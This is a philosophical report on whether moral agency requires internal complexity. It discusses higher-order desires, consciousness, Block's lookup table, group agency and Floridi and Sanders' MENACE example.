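The generality constraint requires thoughts to have parts that the thinker can recombine. With 100 kinds of act and 10 moral predicates, there are 1,000 simple thoughts like "lying is wrong." A system that stored every thought as an indivisible unit would need 1,000 units. With separate parts for acts and predicates, it would need 110 and a way to combine them. So the constraint requires a particular kind of organisation, but one that reduces the number of parts. It gives more support to the claim that moral agents must have the right kind of structure than to the claim that they must have a lot of it.

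### Responsiveness to reasons and understanding

Semler divides responsiveness to moral reasons into three abilities. Suppose the quickest way home means injuring a bystander. A moral agent must notice that the injury is morally relevant, treat it as a reason against going that way, and be able to change its route for that reason. It must also respond to differences between cases. Someone dividing money between two people should be able to change her decision if she learns that one of them has stolen from the other.

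John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza developed the best-known account of responsiveness to reasons in *Responsibility and Control* (1998). They look at the process that produced an action, such as ordinary deliberation, and ask what it would do if the reasons were different. The process must recognise reasons in an intelligible pattern, and some of those reasons must be moral. Suppose someone thinks £100 is too much for a concert ticket but would pay £200. She recognises a good reason not to go when the ticket is £100, but the overall pattern makes no sense.

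Fischer and Ravizza demand much less for acting on reasons than for recognising them. They require only that, in at least one possible situation, the process would recognise a sufficient reason to do otherwise and lead the agent to do otherwise for that reason. A weak-willed thief who sees that he shouldn't steal can therefore still be responsible. They also require the process to be the agent's own, which involves the agent coming to see herself as the source of what she does and as a fair target for praise and blame.

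These conditions require different kinds of structure. An agent that responds to reasons needs enough internal states to respond differently when the reasons differ. An intelligible pattern requires some ordering of reasons, so that a price of £200 counts against going at least as much as a price of £100. An agent that sees itself as a fair target for blame needs a representation of itself. Dennett also requires self-consciousness, but he argues for this from the practice of asking for reasons.

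Moral understanding requires more than responding correctly. Semler imagines a person who follows a moral rulebook and gives every reason its proper weight without understanding any of it. She borrows a test from the philosopher Alison Hills, who connects understanding why something is so with abilities such as following an explanation, giving one in your own words, and drawing the right conclusion in a similar but new case. Someone who understands why it is wrong to read a friend's diary can work out whether it is wrong to read her emails. Tolmeijer and colleagues describe James Moor's related distinction between "explicit ethical agents", which use ethical knowledge to reach decisions, and "fully ethical agents", which can also justify their judgements. The structure that understanding adds is therefore a set of connections between reasons and conclusions that carry over to new cases.

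A being might not need all these capacities for every kind of moral standing. Semler (2025), in *On Artificial Moral Agency*, distinguishes agents whose actions can be wrong from fully-fledged agents who can be responsible for them. Here, "moral agent" means an agent that can be responsible for its actions, so premise 1 may require more than the capacity to do wrong.

### Why should higher-order desires have authority?

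Watson objected to Frankfurt's hierarchy in 1975 on the grounds that second-order desires are still desires. If the addict's craving does not settle what he really wants, it is unclear why a desire about the craving should. Watson asks whether someone could be a wanton about his second-order desires, having them without caring which of them wins. A third-order desire would only raise the same question.

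Watson describes a person who was brought up to think of divorce as wicked and still shrinks from it, though he sees no justification for continuing his own marriage, so his aversion doesn't reflect his present judgement. He could have acquired a second-order desire in the same way, such as a wish to be rid of his sexual feelings. It would be odd if that wish represented his own view merely because it was about another desire.

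In his original essay, Frankfurt had already answered that when someone identifies decisively with a first-order desire, the commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders. Suppose a man wants without reservation to be moved by his desire to concentrate on his work. If we ask whether he also wants to want this, he can properly reply that the question doesn't arise. In *Identification and Wholeheartedness* (1987), Frankfurt compared deciding to stop asking such questions with deciding to stop checking a sum. Someone who has checked the sum and is confident of the result has a good reason to stop, even though she could always check it again.

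This answers the worry about an endless series, but it makes the hierarchy much less important. If a desire gets its authority from decisive commitment, its place in the hierarchy doesn't explain that authority, and Frankfurt still has to explain what the commitment is. As Watson observes, identification seems to explain why certain higher-order desires matter, whereas Frankfurt wanted higher-order desires to explain identification. Frankfurt does have a good account of what the unwilling addict feels. In a passage that Scanlon quotes, Frankfurt says that we should no more identify a person with everything in his mind than with everything that happens in his body. One can accept this without accepting that the order of a desire determines whether a person is identified with it.

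Watson distinguishes valuing from desiring. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his racquet into his opponent's face. He has this desire even though he gives injuring her no value at all, not even a small value that other considerations outweigh. Watson therefore separates a person's valuational system, which ranks states of affairs by their worth, from the motivational system that moves her to act. When a person acts freely, her values guide what she does. For the commuter choosing between walking and the bus, Watson would be interested in the part of her that sets the values and in whether those values move her, which is separate from how she multiplies them by probabilities.

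If Watson is right, premise 1 should not require second-order desires. But his alternative also requires structure, since the valuational and motivational systems must be able to diverge and the first must have considerable influence over the second. His criticism of hierarchies therefore does not show that moral agents can be simple. Watson also raises a problem for both his view and Frankfurt's. The conditioned citizens of *Brave New World* might have the desires and values they want to have. If their conditioning makes them less free or less responsible, then two people with the same present structure could differ in freedom or responsibility because of how they acquired it. This counts against structure being sufficient, but not against its being necessary.

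### Huckleberry Finn

In Mark Twain's novel, Huck helps Jim escape from slavery. Huck has been taught that this is theft from Jim's owner and, as far as he can tell, he believes it. As they approach free territory, his conscience bothers him so much that he decides to turn Jim in. But when two armed men looking for runaway slaves ask whether the man on his raft is white or black, Huck finds that he can't do it and tells them the man is white. Afterwards he thinks he has done wrong and blames his own weakness.

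Nomy Arpaly, in *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003), argues that Huck deserves moral credit. During their time on the river, he has come to see that Jim has hopes and fears like his own. He cannot state this as a moral principle, but it moves him to protect Jim, and it is also what makes protecting Jim right. So he acts for a moral reason, against his own considered judgement. On a less generous reading, he merely gives in to sympathy. Arpaly's reading fits the story better if Huck's response depends on what he has learned about Jim and he would not respond the same way to just anyone in trouble.

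If Arpaly is right, not every action that deserves moral credit requires the agent to ask Korsgaard's question. Huck does ask whether he has a good reason to protect Jim, but he gets the answer wrong. His case is also a problem for Semler's condition that an agent must treat moral reasons as reasons. Jim's humanity moves Huck, but Huck doesn't think of it as a moral reason to lie.

Defenders of reflection can reply that Huck has the capacity to reflect, even though reflecting didn't help him. Semler draws the same distinction about consciousness, between what someone needs to be a moral agent and what she must use on a particular occasion. Huck is therefore not an example of a moral agent who cannot reflect. But if his reflection contributed nothing to the good action, defenders have to explain why he needed the capacity at all. The best explanation concerns responsibility. Because he can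 reflect, someone could ask him why he lied, argue with him about slavery and perhaps change his mind.

We can test that explanation by imagining a boy who sees people as Huck does but cannot examine any of his motives. I think he could protect Jim for the same reason as Huck. It is less clear whether he would be answerable for doing so, since nobody could discuss his reasons with him. He might be a moral subject without being a moral agent. Arpaly's case therefore challenges the claim that acting for moral reasons requires reflection, but it is compatible with the claim that responsibility requires it.

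But the boy would still be complex. He must recognise Jim as someone with fears and plans, remember what Jim has told him, and foresee what the armed men would do. A defender who drops reflection from the list can still point to these other capacities, which may require just as much structure.

### A second-order desire in four lines of code

Premise 2 looks weakest where the required structure is easiest to describe. If a moral agent needs a two-level hierarchy of desires, here is a small program that seems to have one:

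```
desires = {"take drug": 7, "abstain": 5}
wanted = "abstain"
while max(desires, key=desires.get) != wanted:
    desires[wanted] += 1
```

The first line stores the strengths of two "desires", and the second stores which of them should be strongest. The last two lines add 1 to that desire until it is the strongest, so "abstain" rises from 5 to 8 and the program stops. If we capped "abstain" at 6, the program would run forever without making it the strongest, much like the unwilling addict. If we deleted everything after the first line, the program would resemble the wanton.

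There is some case for calling this a second-order desire, because one state is directed at others and changes them so that a particular one prevails. Frankfurt says that second-order volitions express evaluations only in the sense that they are preferences. If premise 1 requires only this pattern, the minimum structure is very small and the argument does not support any interesting complexity requirement.

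But the labels make the program look more like a mind than it is. If "take drug" were changed to "cold tap" and "abstain" to "hot tap", the same four lines could control a bath. The program has no connection with drugs, and nothing in it is about a desire as opposed to some other quantity. The defender has to name something that the program lacks. Saying that four lines are too few for a real desire would beg the question, because the dispute is about whether simple systems can have the relevant capacities.

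Among other things, the system lacks beliefs. On the account that Semler calls popular, a desire is a state that combines with beliefs to produce action. Someone who wants coffee and believes there is some in the kitchen will tend to go there, but if she learns that the jar is empty, she may go to the shop instead. The number 7 does not combine with beliefs in this way. The higher state must also represent the lower one as the system's own desire. And if Dennett is right, the system must be able to ask itself why it has the desire and give itself reasons to change, which it does not do by adding 1.

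Dennett's account also offers a test for when to attribute such states. He is generous with simple beliefs and desires, and allows that even a potted ivy is a very low-grade case, because supposing that it "seeks" the light helps us predict where it will grow. But he tells us to attribute only the simplest attitudes that will account for the behaviour. We can predict everything the four-line program does by counting to three, so we don't need to attribute even a first-order desire to it, let alone a second-order one.

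Some philosophers also require a system to care about what it pursues. *Desire homuncularism* gives AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing system, as an example of a system that intuitively doesn't "really care" about its goals. AlphaGo is far more complex than the four-line program, so if this intuition is right, not every kind of added structure will produce caring. The defender would have to explain which kind does.

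Each addition raises the minimum, but it is hard to say how far. We could give the program a model of two possible situations, two available actions, some beliefs about which situation it is in, and a record of its own priorities, and it would still be short. The requirement becomes more plausible if the beliefs and desires must cover an open-ended range of situations, as ours do. But then much of the structure comes from the breadth of the capacity, and a defender of the requirement must explain why moral agency needs such breadth, since a being in a very small world might face only a few moral questions.

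So premise 2 is hard to accept if a second-order desire is just one state controlling another, but more believable if the desire belongs to a network of beliefs, reasons and a view of oneself. Nobody has worked out the smallest network that would be enough, so k(C) is unknown for the capacity that gives the argument its best chance. Premise 1 also becomes the claim that moral agency needs desires of this richer kind, which Watson's criticism of the hierarchy gives us some reason to doubt.

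### Whether consciousness is one of the capacities

All the structure considered so far is functional: it concerns how states affect one another and behaviour. Phenomenal consciousness, the fact that there is something it is like to be in a state, may not be functional. A philosophical zombie is an imagined being that functions exactly like a human but has no experiences. It screams and pulls its hand off a hot stove, but feels no pain. If moral agency requires consciousness, a zombie would not be a moral agent despite having the same functional structure as a human, so that structure alone would not be enough for moral agency.

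In *Moral zombies* (2021), Carissa Véliz argues that algorithms lack autonomy and responsiveness to reasons because they cannot feel. As Semler presents her argument, we decide how to treat others partly by imagining the pleasure or pain we might cause, and this motivates us. A competent moral agent must have some sense of what pleasure and pain are, though it doesn't need to have experienced every kind of pain. It must also be able to "feel the pull" of reasons.

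Himma reaches a similar conclusion by thinking about accountability. He argues that praise and punishment make sense only as responses to beings that can have conscious states such as pride and shame. Semler concedes that it would be pointless to praise a being without feelings in order to make it happy. But she thinks the being could still deserve praise if it had helped a stranger because helping was right.

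Semler argues that a being without consciousness could have all four of her capacities. Many beliefs and desires have no particular feel. Wanting a marker to write on a whiteboard, for example, usually feels like nothing. A being that had never felt pain could know that those in pain want it to stop, that causing pain is bad, and how pain changes what people do. It could use this information in deciding how to act. People, too, sometimes weigh reasons without feeling pulled by them, or act against a strong feeling because they judge it is misleading them. As for motivation, she thinks a being without consciousness could want others to be well off and act on that desire.

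A stronger objection concerns moral concepts. The philosopher Raffaele Rodogno compares a being without moral emotions to a blind person who has a device for identifying colours. She can apply the word "red" correctly but, he argues, cannot grasp some of its connections, such as those between colours and moods. Similarly, someone who had never felt a moral emotion would not fully grasp "wrong". Semler replies that the blind person still has the concept of red, and can learn both that blue calms people and why. Nobody possesses every aspect of a concept, so Semler asks why moral agency should require the missing one.

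Some of Semler's examples don't quite address Véliz's claim. She points out that we can understand why it is wrong to make an octopus suffer, though we can't imagine what its suffering is like. But we have felt pain ourselves, and Véliz requires only some basic acquaintance with pleasure and pain. Semler acknowledges this and asks the other side to explain more fully why knowing that pain is bad isn't enough, and how feeling pain would help anyone understand morality more broadly. The second is especially hard to explain for a wrong that hurts nobody, such as secretly breaking a promise to someone who has since died.

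Semler also describes a zombie that has harmed someone, knows that this was wrong, can explain why, and offers compensation. She sees no clear reason to deny that it is responsible. But a critic who thinks that moral knowledge requires experience will not accept that the zombie *knows* it did wrong, so the example cannot settle the matter by itself. Semler claims only to have shifted the burden of proof to those who think consciousness is necessary. I think she has, though a better argument from Véliz's side could still meet it.

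The outcome matters for premise 2. If Semler is right, functional structure could provide everything that moral agency requires, and we would still need to find out how much structure each capacity needs. If Véliz is right, we also need to know what consciousness requires. If zombies are impossible because the right functional organisation is always accompanied by experience, requiring consciousness might raise the threshold without adding anything beyond structure. But if consciousness depends on something other than organisation, such as what a brain is made of, a being could have all the structure of a human mind and still lack a capacity that moral agents need.

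## Whether inner structure matters when behaviour is the same

Véliz and Semler disagree about beings that function exactly as we do but feel nothing. A separate question is whether two systems that would behave exactly alike in every situation, actual or possible, could differ in moral agency because they work differently inside. If they could not, then anything that behaves like a moral agent is one, and structure matters only because it makes the behaviour possible.

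### Block's lookup table

*Psychologism and Behaviorism*, a 1981 paper by the philosopher Ned Block, describes a machine that converses by looking up its replies. Its programmers first list every conversation that people could type in an hour in which one party's remarks are all sensible. To keep the replies convincing, they imagine what a particular person, such as Block's Aunt Bertha, would say. When someone types a sentence A, the machine randomly picks a conversation that begins with A and types its second sentence, B. If the person answers C, the machine picks from the conversations that begin with A, B and C, and so on. Block also describes a version that stores the conversations as a branching tree, with a single reply to each series of remarks.

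For an hour, this machine would respond sensibly to anything anyone said. But Block thinks it "has the intelligence of a toaster". He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it, a view he calls psychologism.

The table is enormous even for a short exchange. With a vocabulary of 1,000 words there are 1,000⁵ = 10¹⁵ strings of five words. Suppose that only one in a million of them makes sense, which leaves a billion possible remarks at each turn. The tree needs a reply to every possible series of remarks, so for three turns it must hold

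10⁹ + 10¹⁸ + 10²⁷ ≈ 10²⁷ replies.

That is about a seventh of the number of atoms in a human body. Six turns would take about 10⁵⁴ replies, more than the number of atoms in the earth. For a full hour, Block assumes 100 sentences with 10¹⁵ possibilities each, which makes 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations. The tree is much smaller because it has to anticipate only the other person's 50 sentences, but it would still need about 10⁷⁵⁰ replies.

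Yet the machine's procedure is trivial, since it only looks up what someone has typed in the table and reads off the answer. Each further turn of the conversation makes the table a billion times bigger but doesn't change the procedure, so a system can grow to any size without becoming more intricately organised. In the hierarchy of Kagan and colleagues, the machine would belong in Class II, because it keeps track of its place in the conversation but always applies the same fixed rule.

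Nobody could build the table in a universe with our physics. Block replies that the table only needs to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is. The same goes for moral agency. If the table is conceivable and would not be a moral agent, then behaving like a moral agent isn't the same thing as being one. This leaves open whether any system that could actually exist would behave like a moral agent without being one.

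### Asking the table moral questions

Suppose someone asks the table whether she may read her friend's diary, and it returns the answer that she may not, because her friend trusts her. When she asks about her friend's emails, it returns the answer that the same reasoning applies. If moral understanding consists in giving good explanations and drawing the right conclusions in similar cases, the table has moral understanding. A similar table could also control a robot, which would hand the diary back unread. Block argues that an intelligent being could have senses that register only finitely many different stimuli in a given time, so programmers could in principle list a response to every possible series of stimuli.

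The table has no beliefs about trust or privacy that its verdicts could share, though it contains both words many times. If the stored reply about the diary were changed to "Yes, go ahead", the reply about the emails would stay the same, because no entry depends on any other. A person's verdicts on the two cases depend on the same beliefs about trust and privacy, so if she changed her mind about the diary, she would probably change it about the emails too, or see that she needed to explain why the two cases differ.

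Block says that the machine lacks the "richness" of processing that intelligence requires. He admits that he cannot say exactly what this is, but suggests that it may involve applying abstract principles of learning and problem solving. One could make the idea more definite by requiring that many answers depend on shared grounds. That requirement would also explain why the table seems not to make moral judgements, although it prints moral sentences.

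Block also thinks that the machine only echoes its programmers. He compares it to a man who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. If the machine advised someone to let his rival drown, we would naturally blame whoever wrote that reply. But Block adds in a footnote that the machine would be just as unintelligent if a cosmic accident had produced it. Nobody would then have written the advice, so nobody would be to blame for it. This suggests that the machine fails to be a moral agent because of how it works, regardless of who made it.

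### What a behaviourist can reply

Danaher's *Welcoming Robots into the Moral Circle* defends ethical behaviourism, the view that if something consistently behaves like a being that has moral status, we have sufficient grounds for believing that it has the same status. Danaher is mainly concerned with whether robots are moral patients, but he states his principle for "rights and duties", so it is natural to apply it to agents as well. If the table does everything that leads us to think Aunt Bertha has duties, we must either say that the table has duties too or stop relying on that behaviour in her case.

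Danaher allows that something inside a being, such as consciousness, may ultimately give it moral status. He claims only that we have to infer its presence from what we can observe. He can therefore agree with Block that two systems that behave alike might differ in moral agency, but he would add that we could never be justified in treating them differently.

Danaher says that if we learned that a spouse of twenty years was an alien with a silicon-based biology, it would be remarkably cruel to stop treating her as someone who matters. This seems right, but the example changes only what she is made of, and a silicon brain could remember, reason and reconsider much as ours do. If doctors instead found that her replies came from a device searching a vast recording, it would be much less clear whether she had ever made a promise or broken one. Block likewise says that Martians who process information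 quite differently from us would obviously be intelligent, and he denies intelligence only where the processing is too simple.

Danaher also counts any pattern we can observe from outside as "behaviour", including the functional operations of a brain. That makes his view easier to accept, but it weakens the reply to Block, because once we can open the machine and watch it search its table, it no longer behaves like Aunt Bertha. According to *Danaher's Ethical Behaviourism* (2020), the strongest version of the theory relies on inference to the best explanation. If so, finding the table undermines the inference. The best explanation of an hour of sensible moral conversation is normally that someone is thinking, but the table would give us a different explanation.

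A behaviourist might instead require that a system avoid an exponential explosion of search, which the computer scientists Allen Newell and Herbert Simon held to be the task of intelligence. A lookup table fails this condition. Block answers that adding it means accepting his view, because it is a condition on how the system produces its behaviour. He is right, but the condition also shows why the table is so unlike anything we will meet. A machine small enough to exist cannot store a separate reply to every possible conversation, so it has to build most of its replies from parts it reuses. In practice, then, a long and sensible conversation about right and wrong is good evidence of inner organisation, though not a logical guarantee of it.

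### A table made from a mind

McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, thinks that Block dismisses the table too quickly. He imagines a program that models Aunt Bertha's mind accurately, except perhaps for her conscious experience. The program runs in a loop, reading a remark, updating Bertha's beliefs and replying. Software that speeds up programs often "unrolls" loops by writing out several rounds as separate instructions. Because the conversation lasts only an hour, one could in principle unroll the whole loop and work out every reply in advance. McDermott argues that a series of steps like this, none of which affects what the program does, turns the model of Bertha into Block's table. He sees no plausible point in the series at which the program would stop having a mind, so he concludes that the table has beliefs if the model does.

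This argument is weaker than it looks. The steps preserve the program's outputs, but Block denies that this is enough to preserve a mind. The lack of a sharp boundary also doesn't show that nothing has changed, since a man can go bald one hair at a time. And the steps gradually remove the link between Bertha's beliefs and her answers. In the original program, changing one of her beliefs about trust would change what she says about both diaries and emails. Each round of unrolling writes out more of these answers separately, until none of them depends on the belief.

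McDermott is more persuasive when he argues that the tree of conversations doesn't determine how a machine is organised inside. He estimates that for an hour of ordinary typing, the tree has more than 10¹⁷⁰⁰⁰ points at which the machine must reply. Yet some tens of thousands of bits are enough to give each point its own number. One machine might use those bits to record only its position in the tree, while another might use them to record that Bertha is married, that her husband is called Herb and that the conversation has turned to the weather. Both machines would have the same tree, and so the same behaviour, despite their different organisation.

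### The small network argument

Block's machine is huge and trivially organised. Herzog, Esfeld and Gerstner (2007) instead use very small systems to challenge theories of consciousness. In *Consciousness & the small network argument*, they argue that a tiny network of neurons can meet the criteria of each theory they consider, though hardly anyone would call that network conscious. If consciousness requires only recurrent processing, in which signals return to where they came from, two neurons connected to each other are enough. If it requires neurons to fire in synchrony, three are enough. Some other theories require neurons to compete until one group wins and settles into a stable state, which a network of seven can do.

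Herzog and colleagues imagine 10¹⁰ neurons in a line, each connected only to its neighbours, and see no reason to think this line more capable of consciousness than a line of three. They also consider a measure proposed by Giulio Tononi and Gerald Edelman, which is high when a system contains a tightly connected cluster with many possible internal states. Nine neurons in three groups can score highly on it. Each neuron has 2ᵖ possible states, described by p bits, and the three neurons in a group agree on one bit at a time by majority vote. The first bit takes 100 milliseconds and the second 50, with each taking half as long as the one before, so the neurons finish within 200 milliseconds however large p is.

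The network in that example is small only in its number of neurons. If p is 100, each neuron has about 10³⁰ possible states, so most of the complexity is inside the neurons instead of between them. The examples with two and three neurons do not have this problem.

Herzog and colleagues write only about consciousness. The extension of their argument to moral agency is this report's own, and it runs as follows:

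1. According to some theory, anything that meets criteria C is a moral agent.
2. A handful of simple units can meet C.
3. Therefore, either the handful is a moral agent or the criteria are incomplete.

Suppose the theory says that a moral agent is anything that responds to moral reasons and to blame. We can build a network to match. One unit has the value p = 1 if the system has promised to do something, and otherwise 0. Another has the value h = 1 if doing it would hurt someone. A third unit makes the system act whenever

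p − wh > 0,

where w is the weight it gives to hurting people. Let w start at 0.5. The system then keeps its promise even if this hurts someone, since 1 − 0.5 is more than 0. A fourth unit detects blame and adds 0.5 to w. After one reprimand, p − wh is 1 − 1 = 0, and the system breaks the promise to avoid the harm. With four units, it weighs two moral considerations against each other and mends its ways.

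Few people would call this network a moral agent, so the criteria are probably incomplete. As with the four-line program, nothing in the network connects its labels to what they are supposed to represent, and whoever sets the inputs has to find out whether anyone will be hurt.

A defender of the theory could add that a moral agent must recognise harm for itself in an open-ended range of situations. No network of four units can do that, so the argument doesn't refute the improved theory. But this theory still doesn't require a large number of units as such. Twenty units with two states each have 2²⁰ joint states, enough to give a different state to each of a million situations. The units would also need connections that put them in the right state for the right reason, and we can't learn anything about those connections by counting units.

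Someone might instead accept that the four units are a very modest moral agent. Herzog and colleagues consider a similar response about consciousness, on which every small network has a faint trace of it. They ask whether connecting two networks of three neurons would result in one consciousness, two, or several new ones. The theory gives no reason to expect the single consciousness that each of us has. The same difficulty arises for moral agency. A box containing a million copies of the four-unit network would seem to contain a million very modest agents rather than one agent with better judgement. A defender of the theory would therefore also have to explain when many agents make up one.

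### Corporations and mobs

Philosophers have discussed that question mainly in connection with human groups. Imagine two hundred people pulling down a house. They might be an angry crowd, or they might be employees of a demolition firm whose directors voted to take the job. The people and their movements could be the same in both cases. (The comparison is looser than Block's, because the crowd and the firm would behave differently in other circumstances.)

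Peter French argued in *The Corporation as a Moral Person* (1979) that a corporation can be a moral agent because it has a "corporate internal decision structure". This consists of an organisational chart, which lays out the positions in the company and who answers to whom, and rules for telling when a decision by people in those positions counts as the corporation's. In his example, three executives vote on whether the oil company Gulf should join a uranium cartel. They vote in their official roles, using reports from their subordinates, and the decision fits the company's established policy. French thinks that Gulf then joins the cartel for its own reasons, even if the executives had private motives for their votes.

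A mob has no positions or rules of this kind, so nothing its members do counts as the mob deciding. Its members may each be to blame, but on French's view there is no further agent to blame. He also observes that a corporation can remain the same corporation after everyone in it is replaced, but a crowd cannot remain the same crowd.

But an organisation chart and a set of rules may not be enough to make a group a moral agent. A moral agent needs judgements consistent enough for it to act on and answer for, and a group can follow its rules perfectly and still reach judgements that contradict each other.

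### The discursive dilemma

Christian List and Philip Pettit, in *Group Agency* (2011), illustrate the problem with a court of three judges. The law makes a defendant liable if he had a valid contract and did what it forbade, and not otherwise. Suppose the judges reach these views:

| | Was there a valid contract? | Did he do what it forbade? | Is he liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
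| Judge B | Yes | No | No |
| Judge C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent, but if the court takes a majority vote on every question, it will find that there was a valid contract, that the defendant did what it forbade, and that he is not liable. This is the discursive dilemma. A judge can consistently answer the first two questions in four ways, so there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible panels, and 6 of them produce the contradiction. If all the panels are equally likely, this happens in about 9% of cases.

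List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no voting procedure can do all of the following: accept any consistent views that the members may hold, count the members equally, settle each question in the same way by looking only at the votes on that question, and always produce a complete and consistent set of judgements. To be consistent, a group must give up at least one of the other conditions. The court could vote only on the first two questions and deduce the answer to the third. It would then find the defendant liable, although two of its three judges think he isn't.

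The same thing can happen over time. A company may settle one question in January, another in March, and in June face a third whose answer follows from the first two. If it decides the third by majority vote, it may contradict what it has already decided. To have stable judgements, it must sometimes let its earlier decisions override what most of its members now think. This is why List and Pettit hold that a group agent needs more than majority voting.

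They also give three conditions for holding a group responsible. The group must face a choice that matters morally, so that it could do something good or bad. It must have the understanding and access to evidence needed to judge the options. And it must have enough control to choose between them. A well-run company might meet all three when it decides whether to sell a dangerous drug. A mob would probably fail the second, because it has no way of forming a judgement as a group, apart from the judgements of its members.

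### Do the members do all the moral work?

Many people will object that companies don't understand anything. The directors weigh the evidence, know that poisoning people is wrong, and can feel guilty. On this view, blaming the company is a convenient way of blaming people whose names we don't know.

List and Pettit reply that a group's judgement can differ from that of its members. Suppose a company will close its clinic only if the clinic is losing money, the patients can go elsewhere and there is no cheaper solution. Each of the three directors doubts a different one of these claims and accepts the other two. Every claim therefore has a majority of two to one, and the company closes the clinic under its rules, although every director thinks it should stay open. The patients then turn out to have had nowhere else to go. No director thought the closure was right, so if we may blame only individuals,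 we might find nobody to blame for it.

Garrett (1989) discusses the general claim behind this reply, that a corporation's responsibility sometimes cannot be redistributed to individuals, even in principle. Garrett explains that Patricia Werhane uses the claim to argue that corporations are secondary moral agents, while French takes it as indirect evidence that they are full persons.

The clinic example doesn't quite establish the claim. Two directors were wrong about the patients, and if they were careless, we can blame them for that. All three also chose to keep a rule that could produce a decision none of them supported. If they had all been careful and had good reason to keep the rule, a critic could call the closure a misfortune that was nobody's fault. List and Pettit need a case where the fault lies in the company's procedures and no past or present member is to blame for them. Such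 cases may well exist, since large companies inherit procedures that nobody designed as a whole, but they are harder to describe than cases where a group's decision differs from its members' opinions.

If three machines replaced the three judges and answered the first two questions by tossing coins, the court could still deduce its verdict from the majority answers. Its judgements would be perfectly consistent, but nothing in the court would understand what a contract is. So the rule that makes a court consistent doesn't provide moral understanding, which in a real court comes from the judges. Even if a person's understanding also comes from her parts, none of her neurons understands contracts, whereas every judge does. This difference makes it tempting to attribute all of the court's understanding to the judges.

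According to *Artificial Moral Agency* (Gudmunsen, 2023), philosophers of group agency widely think that a group's beliefs and intentions are functional states that others can suitably interpret as such. On that view, it doesn't matter that a company's judgement depends on people who have their own judgements, as long as it plays the role of a judgement in the company's actions. The objection is strongest if understanding requires more than playing that role. Both sides can still accept French's contrast, because a mob lacks even the functional states.

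### A kind of organisation, not an amount

The test with the diary and the emails can also be applied to courts. When the judges vote only on the first two questions, the verdict depends on the answers. If judge B decides that there was no valid contract, the majority on that question changes, and the verdict changes from liable to not liable. If the judges also vote on liability, the court can keep a verdict that its own findings contradict. The two courts differ by a single rule, which adds almost nothing to their size. But making Block's table a billion times bigger, or adding ten billion neurons to the end of a line, does not make any judgement depend on its grounds.

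This supports requiring a particular kind of organisation, in which a system's judgements depend on shared grounds and on one another, but not a certain number of parts or states. The court of coin-tossers shows that this kind of organisation is not sufficient for moral agency. A single being may still need a great deal of structure to be organised this way, because it has to know for itself what a contract is, while a court can rely on its judges to know that.

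## Programs and animals as simple moral agents

Learning programs are the most promising candidates for simple moral agents, because one well-known definition of moral agency is so broad that even a learning system made of matchboxes can meet it. Animals are not simple in the same way, since even a rat's brain has about 200 million nerve cells. But a rat presumably doesn't reflect on whether its motives are good. If it can still act morally, moral action doesn't require the structure needed for such reflection.

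### Agents at a level of abstraction

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, argue that we can't say whether something is an agent until we have decided which of its features to look at. They call this choice a level of abstraction. It consists of a finite set of observables. Each observable is a variable that has a definite range of values and stands for a feature of the system. For example, when discussing the same car, an owner might talk about the anti-theft device, a mechanic about the engine and an insurer about the market value. They have different models of the car, but none of them is mistaken.

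At a given level, the values of the observables at one moment make up the system's state, and its transition rules determine how it gets from one state to the next. A system is an agent at that level if it meets three criteria:

- Interactivity: the system and its environment can act on each other.
- Autonomy: the system can change its state without this being a direct response to something outside it.
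- Adaptability: its interactions can change the transition rules themselves.

Whether even a rock counts as interactive depends on the choice of observables. Thirty seconds of video would not show it interacting with anything, but a record of several centuries would show the weather wearing it down. The rock would still not be an agent, because it would fail the other two criteria. Adaptability, one of those two, is close to the property that puts a system in Class III of the hierarchy of Kagan and colleagues.

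Floridi and Sanders define a moral agent as an agent capable of actions that can cause moral good or evil. They imagine two agents, H and W, that monitor hospital patients, make decisions based on what they observe, and revise their procedures after successes and failures. H kills a patient and W cures her. One is a human and the other is a machine, but the features used to describe them don't reveal which. Floridi and Sanders conclude that both are moral agents.

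They then define good and evil agents with a threshold. A function f takes the values of the observables and returns a number, and people agree in advance on a tolerance τ. The agent is good if all its actions keep

f(o₁, …, oₙ) ≤ τ,

and evil if some action violates this. (The threshold measures how well an agent acts. It isn't a minimum that something must reach to be an agent.) For a spam filter, f could be the percentage of messages that it sorts wrongly. With a tolerance of 1%, a filter that makes 4 mistakes in 1,000 messages is good and one that makes 30 is evil.

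The definition is harsh if we apply it to individual human actions, since a nurse who was kind for forty years and cruel once would count as evil. Averaging over many actions would fix that. A harder problem is that the filter has no part in deciding what counts as a mistake or how many mistakes are too many. Floridi and Sanders say that people set the tolerance using ethical judgement, so the filter can meet a moral standard without making a moral judgement.

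### MENACE

Floridi and Sanders illustrate their criteria with MENACE, a machine that Donald Michie built from matchboxes and beads to learn noughts and crosses. It has about 300 boxes, one for each position in which it may have to move, counting rotations and reflections as the same. Each box contains beads, with a different colour for each possible move. The operator finds the box for the current position, takes out a bead at random and makes the corresponding move.

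After each game, the operator adjusts the boxes that the machine used, and after enough games the machine stops losing. If the machine lost, he removes the bead he took from each box. If it drew, he puts the bead back with one more of the same colour, and if it won, with three more. Suppose the first box contains four beads for each of the three possible opening moves, so the probability of opening in the centre is 4/12, or about 0.33. If the machine opens in the centre, a win raises this probability to 7/15, or about 0.47, a draw raises it to 5/13, or about 0.38, and a loss lowers it to 3/11, or about 0.27.

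Whether MENACE is an agent depends on what we observe. Someone who watches a single game sees it respond to moves and make its own, but can't see it learn, so at that level it isn't adaptive and isn't an agent. Someone who watches a whole tournament sees its way of choosing moves improve, and at that level it meets all three criteria. But someone who can also see the beads and the instructions sees that the rule never changes. The operator always draws at random from the right box, and only the contents of the boxes vary, so at this level MENACE is again not an agent.

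How the adaptive memristor was classified depended on how it was described in the same way. Kagan and colleagues want to avoid this kind of dependence, whereas Floridi and Sanders build it into their definition.

MENACE does nobody any good or harm by playing noughts and crosses, so it needs "a little contrivance" to become a moral agent. Floridi and Sanders imagine a company selling a computer game in which something like MENACE is the hidden opponent. If it keeps losing, customers will find the game too easy and the product may fail. Floridi and Sanders therefore call the software unethical if it still loses after a set number of games. With a limit of 500, a version that stops losing after 300 games is ethical and one that takes 800 is not.

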